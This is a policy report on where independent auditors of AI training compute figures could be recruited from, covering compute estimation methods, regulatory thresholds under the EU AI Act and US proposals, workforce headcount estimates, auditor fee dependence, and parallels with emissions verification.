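# Where a qualified workforce of AI training compute auditors could come from

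## What a training compute auditor has to check

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations per second. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A training compute auditor is independent of the developer and checks such figures against evidence. No established profession does this yet, so whoever sets up these audits will have to recruit from other occupations. Which occupations are worth considering depends on what the work involves.

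Training compute figures need checking because legal duties now depend on them. Lawmakers wanted to identify the most capable models early, and compute is convenient because it tends to rise with capability and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties cost money, and the developer also determines whether its model exceeds the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, identifies two risks: a developer might report too low a figure, or might not report a training run at all.

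In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, already sets such a threshold at 10^26 operations. The same number appears at the federal level, but only in a draft. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, by House members Obernolte and Trahan (2026), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the same developer. A company is a "frontier developer" under the draft if it has trained such a model, or started to, and took in more than $50 million in the previous year together with its affiliates. The draft also provides for audits by licensed verification organizations, but these would examine how the developer manages catastrophic risk and whether it complies with the act, while the compute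 figure is used to determine which developers the rules cover.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and include the information that shows this. Developers of general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, must also keep technical documentation that states the computational resources used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. They must provide the relevant parts when the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, asks for them.

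Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these reporting duties. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The developer calculates the compute figure and the regulator can ask for the workings, but none of these duties obliges the developer to bring in an outside auditor to check it.

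The American arrangement does involve outside auditors, but not to check training compute. At the end of September 2026, six companies signed a four-point accord with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Deadlines followed in December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the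 pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published deadlines also came without a definition of who qualifies as an auditor.

The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety". The commitments don't mention checking a compute figure, so they don't create a market for compute auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the broader job as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. It lists compute allocation among the things such auditors should see, along with model internals, governance records and staff interviews. A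 safety auditor may therefore use compute records to reach some other conclusion, whereas a compute auditor has to reach a conclusion about the compute figure itself.

### Deciding which operations count

Before calculating the total, the auditor needs to know which operations to count. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and a recital extends this to activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, which could cover a great deal. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule that counts any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or produces training inputs specific to the model's current state. They would exclude failed experiments, abandoned branches, and the compute used to generate synthetic text that other developers could reuse. However, the recital explicitly includes synthetic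 data generation, so an auditor would have to settle that conflict with the regulator before starting.

The choice of what to count as training compute can affect the total more than everything that follows. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Leaving out the search would shrink the total by a factor of more than 500. The choice has mattered less for language models, because pre-training, the long first phase of training, used to take nearly all the compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, a standard later step, added about 1% for Llama 3.1 405B. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, they estimate that everything after pre-training made up roughly 20% of the compute.

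They also suggest that developers need not itemize small techniques if they certify that these add up to less than 20% of the total. This sensibly limits paperwork, but it gives the auditor another claim to check, and checking it takes someone who knows modern training pipelines well enough to notice a missing phase.

### Two estimates and how far they agree

The first estimate starts from the hardware:

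*training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilization*

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data to move through memory and for other calculations to finish. Training runs for large language models typically reach 20% to 60%, so two runs of the same length on identical clusters can differ threefold in compute.

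The other inputs are also easy to get wrong. Peak speed depends on the number format. An Nvidia H100, the chip used for many models of Llama's generation, peaks near 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and at about twice that with 8-bit numbers, so an auditor who reads the wrong line of the datasheet is off by a factor of two. Runs that mix formats are harder still. When two jobs share a chip, current tools can't attribute its utilization to one or the other. In that case, Erben and colleagues would use the smallest format's peak speed as the baseline, accepting that this may overstate the total. Time and chip count are hard to track in large runs because, at a scale of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour and the number of working chips keeps changing. The study suggests that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. An auditor then has to sample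 chips and days and trace the averages back to the raw logs, much as a financial auditor traces a total back to invoices.

The second estimate needs no hardware data at all:

*training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Tokens are the chunks of text the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the token, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters in that part count as active. If a developer freezes some parameters during a training phase, those take four operations per token instead of six. Very long training texts require additional operations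 that the formula leaves out.

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures. Across 23 models with enough public data, the two differed by an average factor of 1.4, and they cite earlier work in which the gap stayed within a factor of two. A gap of more than ten they would treat as evidence of non-compliance. For the official total they propose an average of the two, a geometric mean in the main text and a harmonic mean in the annex. (At a typical gap the choice of mean moves the result by about 1%, so the inconsistency matters little.)

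This comparison works well for catching gross errors but poorly for judging runs near a threshold. If a run actually took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two honest estimates could fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold.

Developers usually calculate utilization from the model itself, by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six times the active parameters and dividing by the peak speed of all the chips. When that figure is put into the hardware formula, the number of chips, the peak speed and the time all cancel, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. This is the same calculation as the model-based estimate, so the agreement between the two isn't evidence that either is right. To make the comparison useful, the auditor needs a utilization figure from another source, such as activity counters on the chips or a short test run that the auditor watches. Someone who has run a large cluster would probably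 ask about this right away, while a careful accountant might never think to.

Even with independent inputs, a developer that falsifies its records consistently will pass. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing submitted figures can't by itself detect fraud, and that direct verification would need the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. The auditors discussed in this report would be that third party.

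### Llama 3.1 405B, worked through

Meta published enough about this model to try the method out. The parameter formula comes first. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and the published total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A more detailed calculation that accounts for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more according to the study. Both figures are far above the EU threshold and below the one in the American draft.

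Meta used 16,384 H100 chips. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each and an assumed utilization of 40%, the cluster performs about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It would need 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days, to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 26.4 million chip-hours. In the same 67 days, it would have performed 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilization and 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 60%.

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives the training time of the 405B model as 30.84 million chip-hours, 17% more than the estimate. An auditor would try to explain this gap. The more detailed operation count raises the estimate to 28.2 million chip-hours, which closes about two-fifths of it. Hardware failures probably don't explain the rest, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced the Llama 3 run's utilization by only about 1%. Fine-tuning is also too small to explain it. The most likely explanation is that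 average utilization was nearer 37% than 40%, but some of the hours could also have gone to work that the formula doesn't count. An auditor could determine this from the job scheduler's logs, which record what ran on which chips and when.

An auditor can also check the reported chip-hours against electricity use. The model card gives the rated power of each chip as 700 watts. At that power, 16,384 chips draw 11.5 megawatts and use 18.5 gigawatt-hours over 26.4 million chip-hours, or 21.6 gigawatt-hours over the chip-hours Meta reported. These figures cover only the chips, while a meter at the edge of the building also registers servers, network equipment and cooling. If these double the draw to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the meter should show about 37 gigawatt-hours for the 67 days.

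The weakness of this check is that it relies on assumptions. If an auditor read 37 gigawatt-hours off the meter and assumed 1.2 kilowatts per chip instead of 1.4, the answer would be 30.8 million chip-hours. That would almost exactly match Meta's number, but only because the auditor had guessed wrong about the cooling. To be useful, the check needs readings from the halls that held the training cluster, taken often enough to show when the run started and stopped. The auditor could compare these with the utility's invoices, the logs of the power distribution units and the chips' own power sensors. Even good readings mostly confirm that the chips were running. They give only a rough idea of how hard the chips were working, because a chip waiting for data still draws power.

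The AI Act already requires developers to document energy consumption, but the figure can be "known or estimated", so a developer could derive it from the same chip-hours the auditor wants to test. Erben and colleagues think sufficiently detailed energy data could support an independent estimate, and they point to corporate environmental reporting as another possible source.

### Cloud providers' records

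Many developers rent their chips from companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which keep records for billing and performance monitoring. These records are attractive evidence because the developer did not produce them. They can help an auditor tell whether a customer was training a large model, since using tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for weeks is a strong sign of it. An auditor can also work out how much computing the customer could have done from the chips available and the hours of use, or more precisely from data traffic within and between the machines.

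The records give only an upper limit on training compute, because they cover everything the customer did on the rented cluster. Separating one training run from experiments and from serving users takes more detailed data and someone who can interpret the traffic patterns. A developer that wanted to hide something could also split a run among several providers. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues find the EU's legal authority to demand such records unclear, so they suggest a possible voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud provider for the data as proof of compliance.

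Asking the cloud provider about compute use is much less useful for some of the largest developers, such as Google, because the provider and the developer are the same company or closely tied. Meta trained Llama on its own cluster, so there was no outside provider to ask.

### Looking for runs that nobody declared

The checks described so far test a declared figure. An undeclared run has no such figure, so the auditor must check whether the list of runs is complete, which in most kinds of audit is harder than testing a stated figure. The size of modern chip fleets makes it harder still. Meta announced in 2024 that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. A fleet of that size provides about 3 billion chip-hours a year, and the whole Llama 3.1 405B run would take 1% of them. At 40% utilization, the 16,384 chips of the Llama cluster alone would pass 10^25 FLOP in under 18 days.

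One approach is for a regulator to keep a map of large clusters and their owners, using public announcements, mandatory disclosure and chip sellers' records of big transactions. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s. The Llama cluster, which peaked at about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, would have fallen below that threshold. A regulator could also require cloud providers to identify their largest customers, as banks do under money-laundering rules. Erben and colleagues mention satellite images and energy tracking as a last resort for suspected persistent offenders.

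Auditors can also start from the model's performance, which improves fairly predictably with compute. If a model does much better on standard tests than its declared compute would suggest, that is a reason to investigate further but little more, since better data and better algorithms produce the same pattern and developers work to find both.

Auditors can also learn about training runs from insiders. The AI Office now runs a whistleblower tool, Mätzler reports, and an engineer who worked on an undeclared run knows more about it than anyone could learn from satellite images. To use a tip, an auditor has to interview the informant, corroborate the account, and have some sense of why the informant came forward.

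These checks can't provide certainty. A tamper-resistant log on every chip would solve the problem technically, but no usable version exists yet. Brundage and colleagues reach a similar judgment about safety audits. They describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible, and an auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. In the near future, a compute auditor could reasonably sign a statement that a declared figure is about right, but would have to be much more guarded about stating that there were no other runs.

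### The skills each step needs

The steps require people with quite different skills. Knowing how to read a power meter properly is little help in understanding why a frozen parameter takes four operations, and neither skill does much to prepare someone to interview a whistleblower. For safety audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia where one organization lacks the full range of skills, and this seems likely to apply to compute audits too. The table gives the main skill for each step, and a second where the first would not be enough.

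| Step | What the auditor has to establish | Main records | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the count | Which training phases and techniques belong in the total | Legal definition, training plan, data-flow diagrams | Knowledge of training methods |
| Hardware estimate: chips and hours | That this many chips ran for this long on this job | Asset register, scheduler logs, sampled chip logs | Evidence and sampling |
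| Hardware estimate: speed and utilization | Which number format applied and how busy the chips were | Datasheets, chip counters, observed test runs | Cluster operation |
| Parameter estimate | Active parameters and tokens in each phase | Architecture files, training-data statistics | Knowledge of training methods |
| Comparison of the two | Whether they agree on independent evidence, and what explains any gap | Both calculations with all their inputs | Evidence and sampling; knowledge of training methods |
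| Cloud providers' records | How much computing the developer rented and what kind of work it was | Bills, hardware configurations, network traffic data | Cluster operation; evidence and sampling |
| Energy use | Whether the electricity fits the claimed chip-hours | Hall meters, utility invoices, power distribution logs | Metering |
| Undeclared runs | Whether the list of runs is complete | Chip purchases, cluster maps, test scores, tips from staff | Investigation |

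## Estimating how many auditors are needed

A rough headcount takes one line of arithmetic:

*auditors = developers × audits per developer each year × person-days per audit ÷ working days per auditor each year*

Choosing the inputs is the hard part of this estimate because there are no time sheets from past audits. The numbers in the three cases below are assumptions unless a source is named.

### Periodic audits, embedded teams and a standing presence

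Under periodic audits, a team visits after each large training run to check the compute figure. Suppose ten developers each complete four such runs a year, an audit takes 100 person-days (four people for five weeks), and an auditor has 180 days a year for audits after leave, training and internal work. The number of auditors needed is then 10 × 4 × 100 / 180, or about 22. The length of an audit is probably the most uncertain input. At 50 person-days the estimate falls to 11, and at 200 it rises to 44. These estimates don't account for any time saved by AI tools.

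The number of audits could also grow. Brundage and colleagues want a safety audit's findings to expire once their assumptions no longer hold, and they want new reviews after events such as a model release. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the regulator three times: when they allocate the compute (typically three to four weeks before training begins), when training ends, and when the model is final. If auditors had to respond each time, 100 days per run might not be enough.

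An embedded team stays inside the company all year, so the estimate doesn't depend on the number of training runs. Six companies signed the White House accord, and a team of six has room for a lead auditor and one specialist in each of the five skills the work requires, so embedding a team at each company would take 36 auditors. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-level access to its internal systems. Anthropic's own announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, puts their number at six. They assess safety in general, so their number shows how large a team one developer was willing to host but is little evidence of how many people a compute check needs.

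Thirty-six people is about the size of METR, which had 35 staff in August 2026, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), the Chinese finance site 金融界's relay of a Business Insider report. Demand for embedded teams may spread beyond the six companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for input on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

The most demanding arrangement is to station auditors at the data centers permanently. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, lists 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Keeping one auditor at each site every working day, about 250 days a year, takes 1.4 people per site if each auditor works 180 days, or about 138 people for the whole list. Covering nights and weekends as well takes 8,760 hours a year at each site. One auditor works 1,440 hours (180 days of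 eight hours), so each site needs about six people and the total is more than 600.

Even that would leave most of the world's AI compute unwatched. In September 2026, when the list had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that they held 44% of global AI compute. If the rest is in sites of the same average size, there are about 195 sites in all, and staffing them with auditors on weekdays would take about 270 people. The real number of sites is probably higher, since the largest are the easiest to find.

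A regulator could start with the biggest sites. The five largest by power have 4.4 gigawatts, 28% of the capacity on Epoch AI's list. Staffing a weekday post at all five takes only seven people. Some sites serve several developers, so one auditor's observations can support several audits. Epoch AI names SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, the largest site.

A training run can exceed the EU threshold without using one of the largest sites, so watching only those sites could miss it. With cooling included, the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B would have drawn about 23 megawatts, so a 50-megawatt site, near the bottom of Epoch's range, could power two of them. One such cluster passes 10^25 FLOP within weeks but needs almost six months to reach 10^26, so a higher threshold leaves fewer sites to watch. Someone stationed in the server hall can see chips and power use but not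 parameter or token counts, so a permanent on-site presence would add to periodic audits rather than replace them.

### How many developers and models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP contained 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers as of about June 2025. Two have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced roughly two models above 10^25 FLOP a month during 2024. If that pace continued, the total would be near 70 by December 2026.

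The pace has probably risen. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would pass 10^25 in the coming months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above the higher threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. These projections count a base model and everything its developer later builds on it as one model, so a law that treats each major update as a new model would lead to more audits.

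If 12 developers together release two models a month, each releases an average of two a year, so the four runs per developer assumed above are on the high side. Four allows for major updates and for runs that never lead to a release, but someone who thinks these are rare could reasonably halve the estimate from 22 auditors to 11.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, assumed a similar number of developers. Their accompanying statement says they assumed 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. At four runs each, those companies would require 11 to 33 auditors. The experts also want the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and 22 compute auditors would fill more than a fifth of those posts.

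Epoch's list is also evidence of how little outsiders know about training compute. Epoch labels only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch often inferred compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known figures, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Nine of the 33 models have estimates below 2 × 10^25, and Epoch lists another 22 models that it thinks are under the threshold but can't rule out being over it. So for 31 of 55 models, an audit could plausibly change which duties the developer has.

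Audits of the largest runs matter much less for deciding whether they exceed a threshold. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and an error of a factor of two would still leave it far above both thresholds. A regulator short of auditors could reserve full audits for runs near a threshold. If half of the 40 runs in the periodic case got a full audit and the other half got a 20-day check, 13 people could do the work.

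### How the threshold changes the headcount

Erben and colleagues forecast between 25 and 2,007 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The range is so wide partly because it covers three dates, from August 2025 to August 2026, and runs from the lowest point on the chart to the highest. Epoch had already counted more than 25 such models by June 2025. Nothing in later counts points to a number near 2,007, so that figure mainly shows how uncertain such forecasts are. At 100 person-days per model, auditing every model in one year would take 14 people for 25 models and 1,115 people for 2,007.

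*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a narrower forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore roughly halve the number of models. In mid-2025, the same change would have cut Epoch's list from 33 models to two with estimates above 10^26, though several others had no numerical estimate. A fixed threshold limits the workload when it is close to the compute used in the largest training runs, but this effect weakens as ordinary models catch up.

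Alternatively, the threshold could stay a factor of ten below the largest known training run, which is one of the options Erben and colleagues describe. Today that would put it at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch projects that 11 notable models within a factor of ten of the largest run will be released in 2030 in its median scenario, 3 in its conservative scenario and 56 in its aggressive one. Auditing all 56 would require only 31 auditors.

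| Models that get an audit within one year | Number of models | Auditors at 100 person-days each |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030 (Epoch AI) | 3 to 56 | 2 to 31 |
| The most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues would prefer | 10 to 20 | 6 to 11 |
| Four runs at each of ten developers | 40 | 22 |
| All above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*) | 45 to 148 | 25 to 82 |
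| All above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*) | 103 to 306 | 57 to 170 |
| All above 10^25 in the Joint Research Centre forecast (Erben and colleagues) | 25 to 2,007 | 14 to 1,115 |

The last three rows overstate the permanent need for auditors because they count the audits of all existing models as a single year's work. Once auditors have cleared that backlog, they would only have new models to audit. At the 2024 pace of two new models a month above 10^25 FLOP, that would take 13 people.

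Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, partly because the regulator can assess only a limited number of models. Bertuzzi noted in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update. Anyone hiring auditors may have to do so before the Commission decides, and the same team could be far too small or half idle depending on the decision.

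### What a short client list does to the supply of auditors

All the more likely scenarios involve only five to fifteen developers. This small number affects how many people will train as auditors, as well as how many auditors are needed.

Audits would come in bursts because developers decide when training runs start, and a large run usually lasts two to four months. If half of the 40 audits in the periodic case fell in a single quarter, those 20 audits would take 2,000 person-days. One auditor has 45 working days in a quarter, so the firm would need 44 people for those three months and about 15 for the rest of the year. It could employ 44 and find other work for most of them outside the busy quarter, or employ 22 and make developers wait.

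An audit firm also has little reason to train people for a few buyers, especially when a legislature can remove the demand for audits. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the state's frontier AI bill lost its requirement for independent audits from 2030 during negotiations, and its revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.

Each client also requires setup work that doesn't depend on how often the auditor visits. The team has to learn the developer's scheduler, its logging software and how it divides training into phases, and may need a secure room. If this takes 60 person-days for each of ten clients, it occupies more than three auditors for a year before anyone checks a figure. A firm that audits a developer four times a year can spread those 60 days over four audits instead of one. This favors keeping the same firm for each developer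 for a long time, which makes the relationship harder for either side to end.

The developer is still in the stronger position, because it can replace an auditor more easily than a specialist auditor can replace one of six clients. Brundage and colleagues worry about companies shopping for favorable auditors and want standard terms of engagement to prevent it. The imbalance can influence an audit even if the developer makes no threats, because the auditor knows what losing the contract would cost, and the compute estimate leaves plenty of room for judgment about what to count and which utilization figure to trust.

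### The arithmetic of fee dependence

Fee dependence is the share of an audit firm's income that comes from one client. In financial auditing, 10% and 15% are common benchmarks for when this share threatens the auditor's independence. If a compute audit firm's only income is equal fees from its clients, each client's share is one divided by the number of clients. The firm then needs at least seven clients to stay below 15% (14.3% each) and at least eleven to stay below 10% (9.1% each).

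Assuming equal fees understates how much a firm may depend on its largest client. If one of eleven clients pays twice as much as each of the others, it also provides 16.7% of the firm's fees. Competition increases this dependence. With equal fees, a single firm that audited all 12 developers on Epoch's list would get 8.3% of its fees from each, but two firms with six clients each would get 16.7% from each client, and three firms with four each would get 25%. The usual advice to have several competing auditors so that none becomes complacent therefore conflicts directly with the usual advice on independence.

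In money, if a developer pays a firm $2 million a year, the firm needs a total income of more than $20 million to stay below 10%, or more than $13.3 million to stay below 15%. Six clients at $2 million bring in $12 million. The firm then needs more than $8 million from elsewhere to meet the stricter benchmark, but only a little over $1.3 million for the looser one. (For an embedded team of six, $2 million is about $333,000 per person, out of which the firm has to pay salaries, overheads and secure facilities.)

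### Ways to reduce the dependence

The easiest remedy is to raise the limit. At 20%, a firm with six equal clients would comply, and the regulator could require firms to publish each client's share so that readers of an audit can judge for themselves. But a higher limit removes the protection in a market where clients are unusually powerful, so it makes sense only as a temporary measure with an end date.

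Another remedy is income from other assurance work. A large accounting firm with an income of $1 billion would get 0.2% of it from a $2 million client and pass any benchmark, although the partner whose career depends on that client would still have a lot to lose. A small specialist firm has to get the extra income from companies that don't train frontier models, for example by checking emissions reports or the energy use of ordinary data centers. Safety audits are the obvious growth area now that the White House accord calls for them, but the buyers are the same six companies. If all six bought a safety audit for a further $2 million each, each would still provide 16.7% of the firm's income, and if only one did, its share would rise to 29%.

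Audits of cloud providers come closer to the auditors' skills because they would use much of the same evidence. Erben and colleagues point out that outsiders can verify hardware use without seeing proprietary details of the model. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. Two of these are among the six accord signatories, so adding the other three makes nine clients with 11.1% each, which meets the 15% benchmark but not the 10% one. Checks on chip exports could supply the remaining two clients, perhaps operators of foreign data centers who have to show that restricted chips are where the seller declared them. Creating either market would require a legal duty, and the new clients would not be fully separate from the old ones. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses, and the Oracle site at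 Abilene serves OpenAI.

A single publicly funded body would remove client fees. It could move auditors between developers as runs finish, which evens out the work, and could justify training people because it would employ them afterwards. If the money came from a compulsory levy on developers, they would still pay but could not withdraw payment from an auditor they disliked. The 36 people in the embedded case would cost $12 million a year at $333,000 each.

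Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments have enough technical expertise, capacity and agility to do the whole task themselves. They prefer private auditors overseen by a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Their argument is persuasive for safety audits, where methods are unsettled and competition may produce better ones. Compute audits are narrower and have too few clients to sustain much competition, so the case for a single auditing body is stronger for them. As a compromise, a public fund could pay private firms and assign them to developers.

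An evaluator can operate without developers' fees, as METR does. 金融界 reports that METR accepts no money from frontier developers or their employees, although it does accept computing resources from developers. It depends on donors instead, which is also a risk but doesn't give an audited company control over its budget.

### Whether a small need is easier to meet

If the world needs only 20 to 40 compute auditors, a recruiter could find them by approaching every plausible candidate individually. Money would hardly be an obstacle, as $2 million is 0.4% of the $500 million in revenue at which California's heaviest duties begin. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that the field could grow very quickly under clear rules, and that more employees of AI companies might then join METR.

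This seems largely right for the first round of hiring, because the headcount is small enough that nobody needs to wait for universities to offer a degree in the subject. But METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says that METR can raise the money it needs and is limited by a lack of qualified people. The shortage may be milder for compute audits, which draw on a wider range of occupations than METR's research does, but their specialists in training methods would come from much the same group.

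The small number becomes a disadvantage once the team exists. A team of 22 covering five skills has about four people per skill, so two resignations can halve its capacity to check, say, cluster utilization. If a fifth of a 36-person workforce leaves each year, about seven people need replacing. That is too few to support a course, a professional examination, or even a steady supply of junior staff learning from senior ones, and each departure starts another individual search. A standing presence at data centers, with 138 people or more, would be much harder to staff in its first year but could support regular training afterwards, and technicians, who are easier to find, could do much of the work.

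## Recruiting emissions verifiers and financial auditors

Much of a compute audit is ordinary auditing, in which an outsider traces a company's reported total back to the underlying records. Emissions verifiers do this with greenhouse gases, financial auditors do it with money, and IT auditors do something similar with computer systems. People from these fields already know how to weigh evidence and how to deal with a client that wants a quick signature. They don't know what happens inside a training run, so the question is how much they must learn and how much they can get from a specialist.

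### How emissions verification works

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) requires power plants, factories, airlines and shipping companies to surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Operators calculate their own emissions, so they face much the same temptation to underreport as an AI developer near a compute threshold. An accredited independent verifier must therefore check each annual report under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018).

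For a gas-fired plant, the calculation looks a lot like the hardware formula for training compute:

*emissions = fuel burned × energy per unit of fuel × emissions per unit of energy*

A plant that burns 50 million cubic meters of gas with an energy content of 36 megajoules per cubic meter uses 1,800 terajoules. At 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule, it emits about 101,000 tonnes. The verifier checks the gas meter's calibration certificate, adds up the daily readings, compares the total with the supplier's invoices and checks the source of the energy content figure. According to DEHSt, Germany's emissions trading authority, the verifier also inspects the site and compares the actual installation with the one the authorities approved. This can reveal a boiler that the operator didn't report.

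California's program works similarly. Large emitters report each year to the California Air Resources Board, which accredits both individual verifiers and their firms. Each verifier takes the board's training and passes an exam. Leading a verification normally requires further experience under an accredited lead verifier, and work in some industries, such as oil and gas, also requires a specialist accreditation. Such a scheme could include a compute specialty. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar accreditation program for AI safety audits, with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties.

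The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) counts 94 verifiers accredited for installations in 2024 and 17 for aviation. With 8,704 installations in the system, that is about 93 for each verifier. The count has no entry for Italy, so the true number is somewhat higher. These are mostly firms, and if each has ten qualified people, the workforce is around 940. (The ten is a guess.)

The quality of the verifiers' work is harder to judge. In 2024, national authorities rejected 37 verified reports from installations, suspended one verifier and withdrew no accreditations. This could mean that the verifiers are careful, or that the authorities seldom look closely. Sweden analyzed only 5% of its installations' reports in detail and Germany 27%, although Estonia analyzed all of them.

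### What a verifier could do in a data center

An emissions verifier could take over the energy cross-check almost immediately. The electricity meter on a server hall has a calibration certificate and a defined boundary, as a gas meter does. The verifier would check whether the office wing is on the same circuit and, if the meter was offline for two days, who filled in the missing readings. Verifiers would also be used to tracing a reported total, such as chip-hours, to daily records and walking through a building to check the equipment against a list.

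The work becomes unfamiliar to emissions verifiers when they reach the scheduler's logs. When a training job fails and restarts, it may appear under a new job number, and an outsider can't tell whether the two entries belong to one run. The logs also don't show whether the chips used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Nothing in emissions work helps a verifier check how many of a model's parameters are active.

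Verifiers would also have to get used to much looser tolerances. Under the EU ETS, an error of 5% is normally material, or 2% for installations that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. The two estimates of training compute differ by an average factor of 1.4. A verifier who applied the usual standard would refuse to sign nearly every compute report, so the regulator has to set a separate tolerance for compute before it can make good use of verifiers. That tolerance might depend on how close the run is to a threshold.

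Verifiers could probably learn enough for the energy step from a few weeks of instruction in how data centers distribute and meter power. Learning to read scheduler logs without help might take them three to six months, most of it spent working on real clusters. Teaching them enough about model architecture to challenge a developer's parameter count would take much longer, so it makes more sense to hire someone who already knows the subject. These times are guesses, but the order of difficulty is probably right.

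### What the carbon border levy shows about capacity

The EU has just tried to expand this workforce quickly. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) puts a carbon price on imported steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, electricity and hydrogen, and has been fully in force since January 2026. Importers declare the emissions from making their goods, using either default values set by the EU or the producer's actual figures. An accredited verifier must check any actual figures, which creates work for verifiers at factories all over the world.

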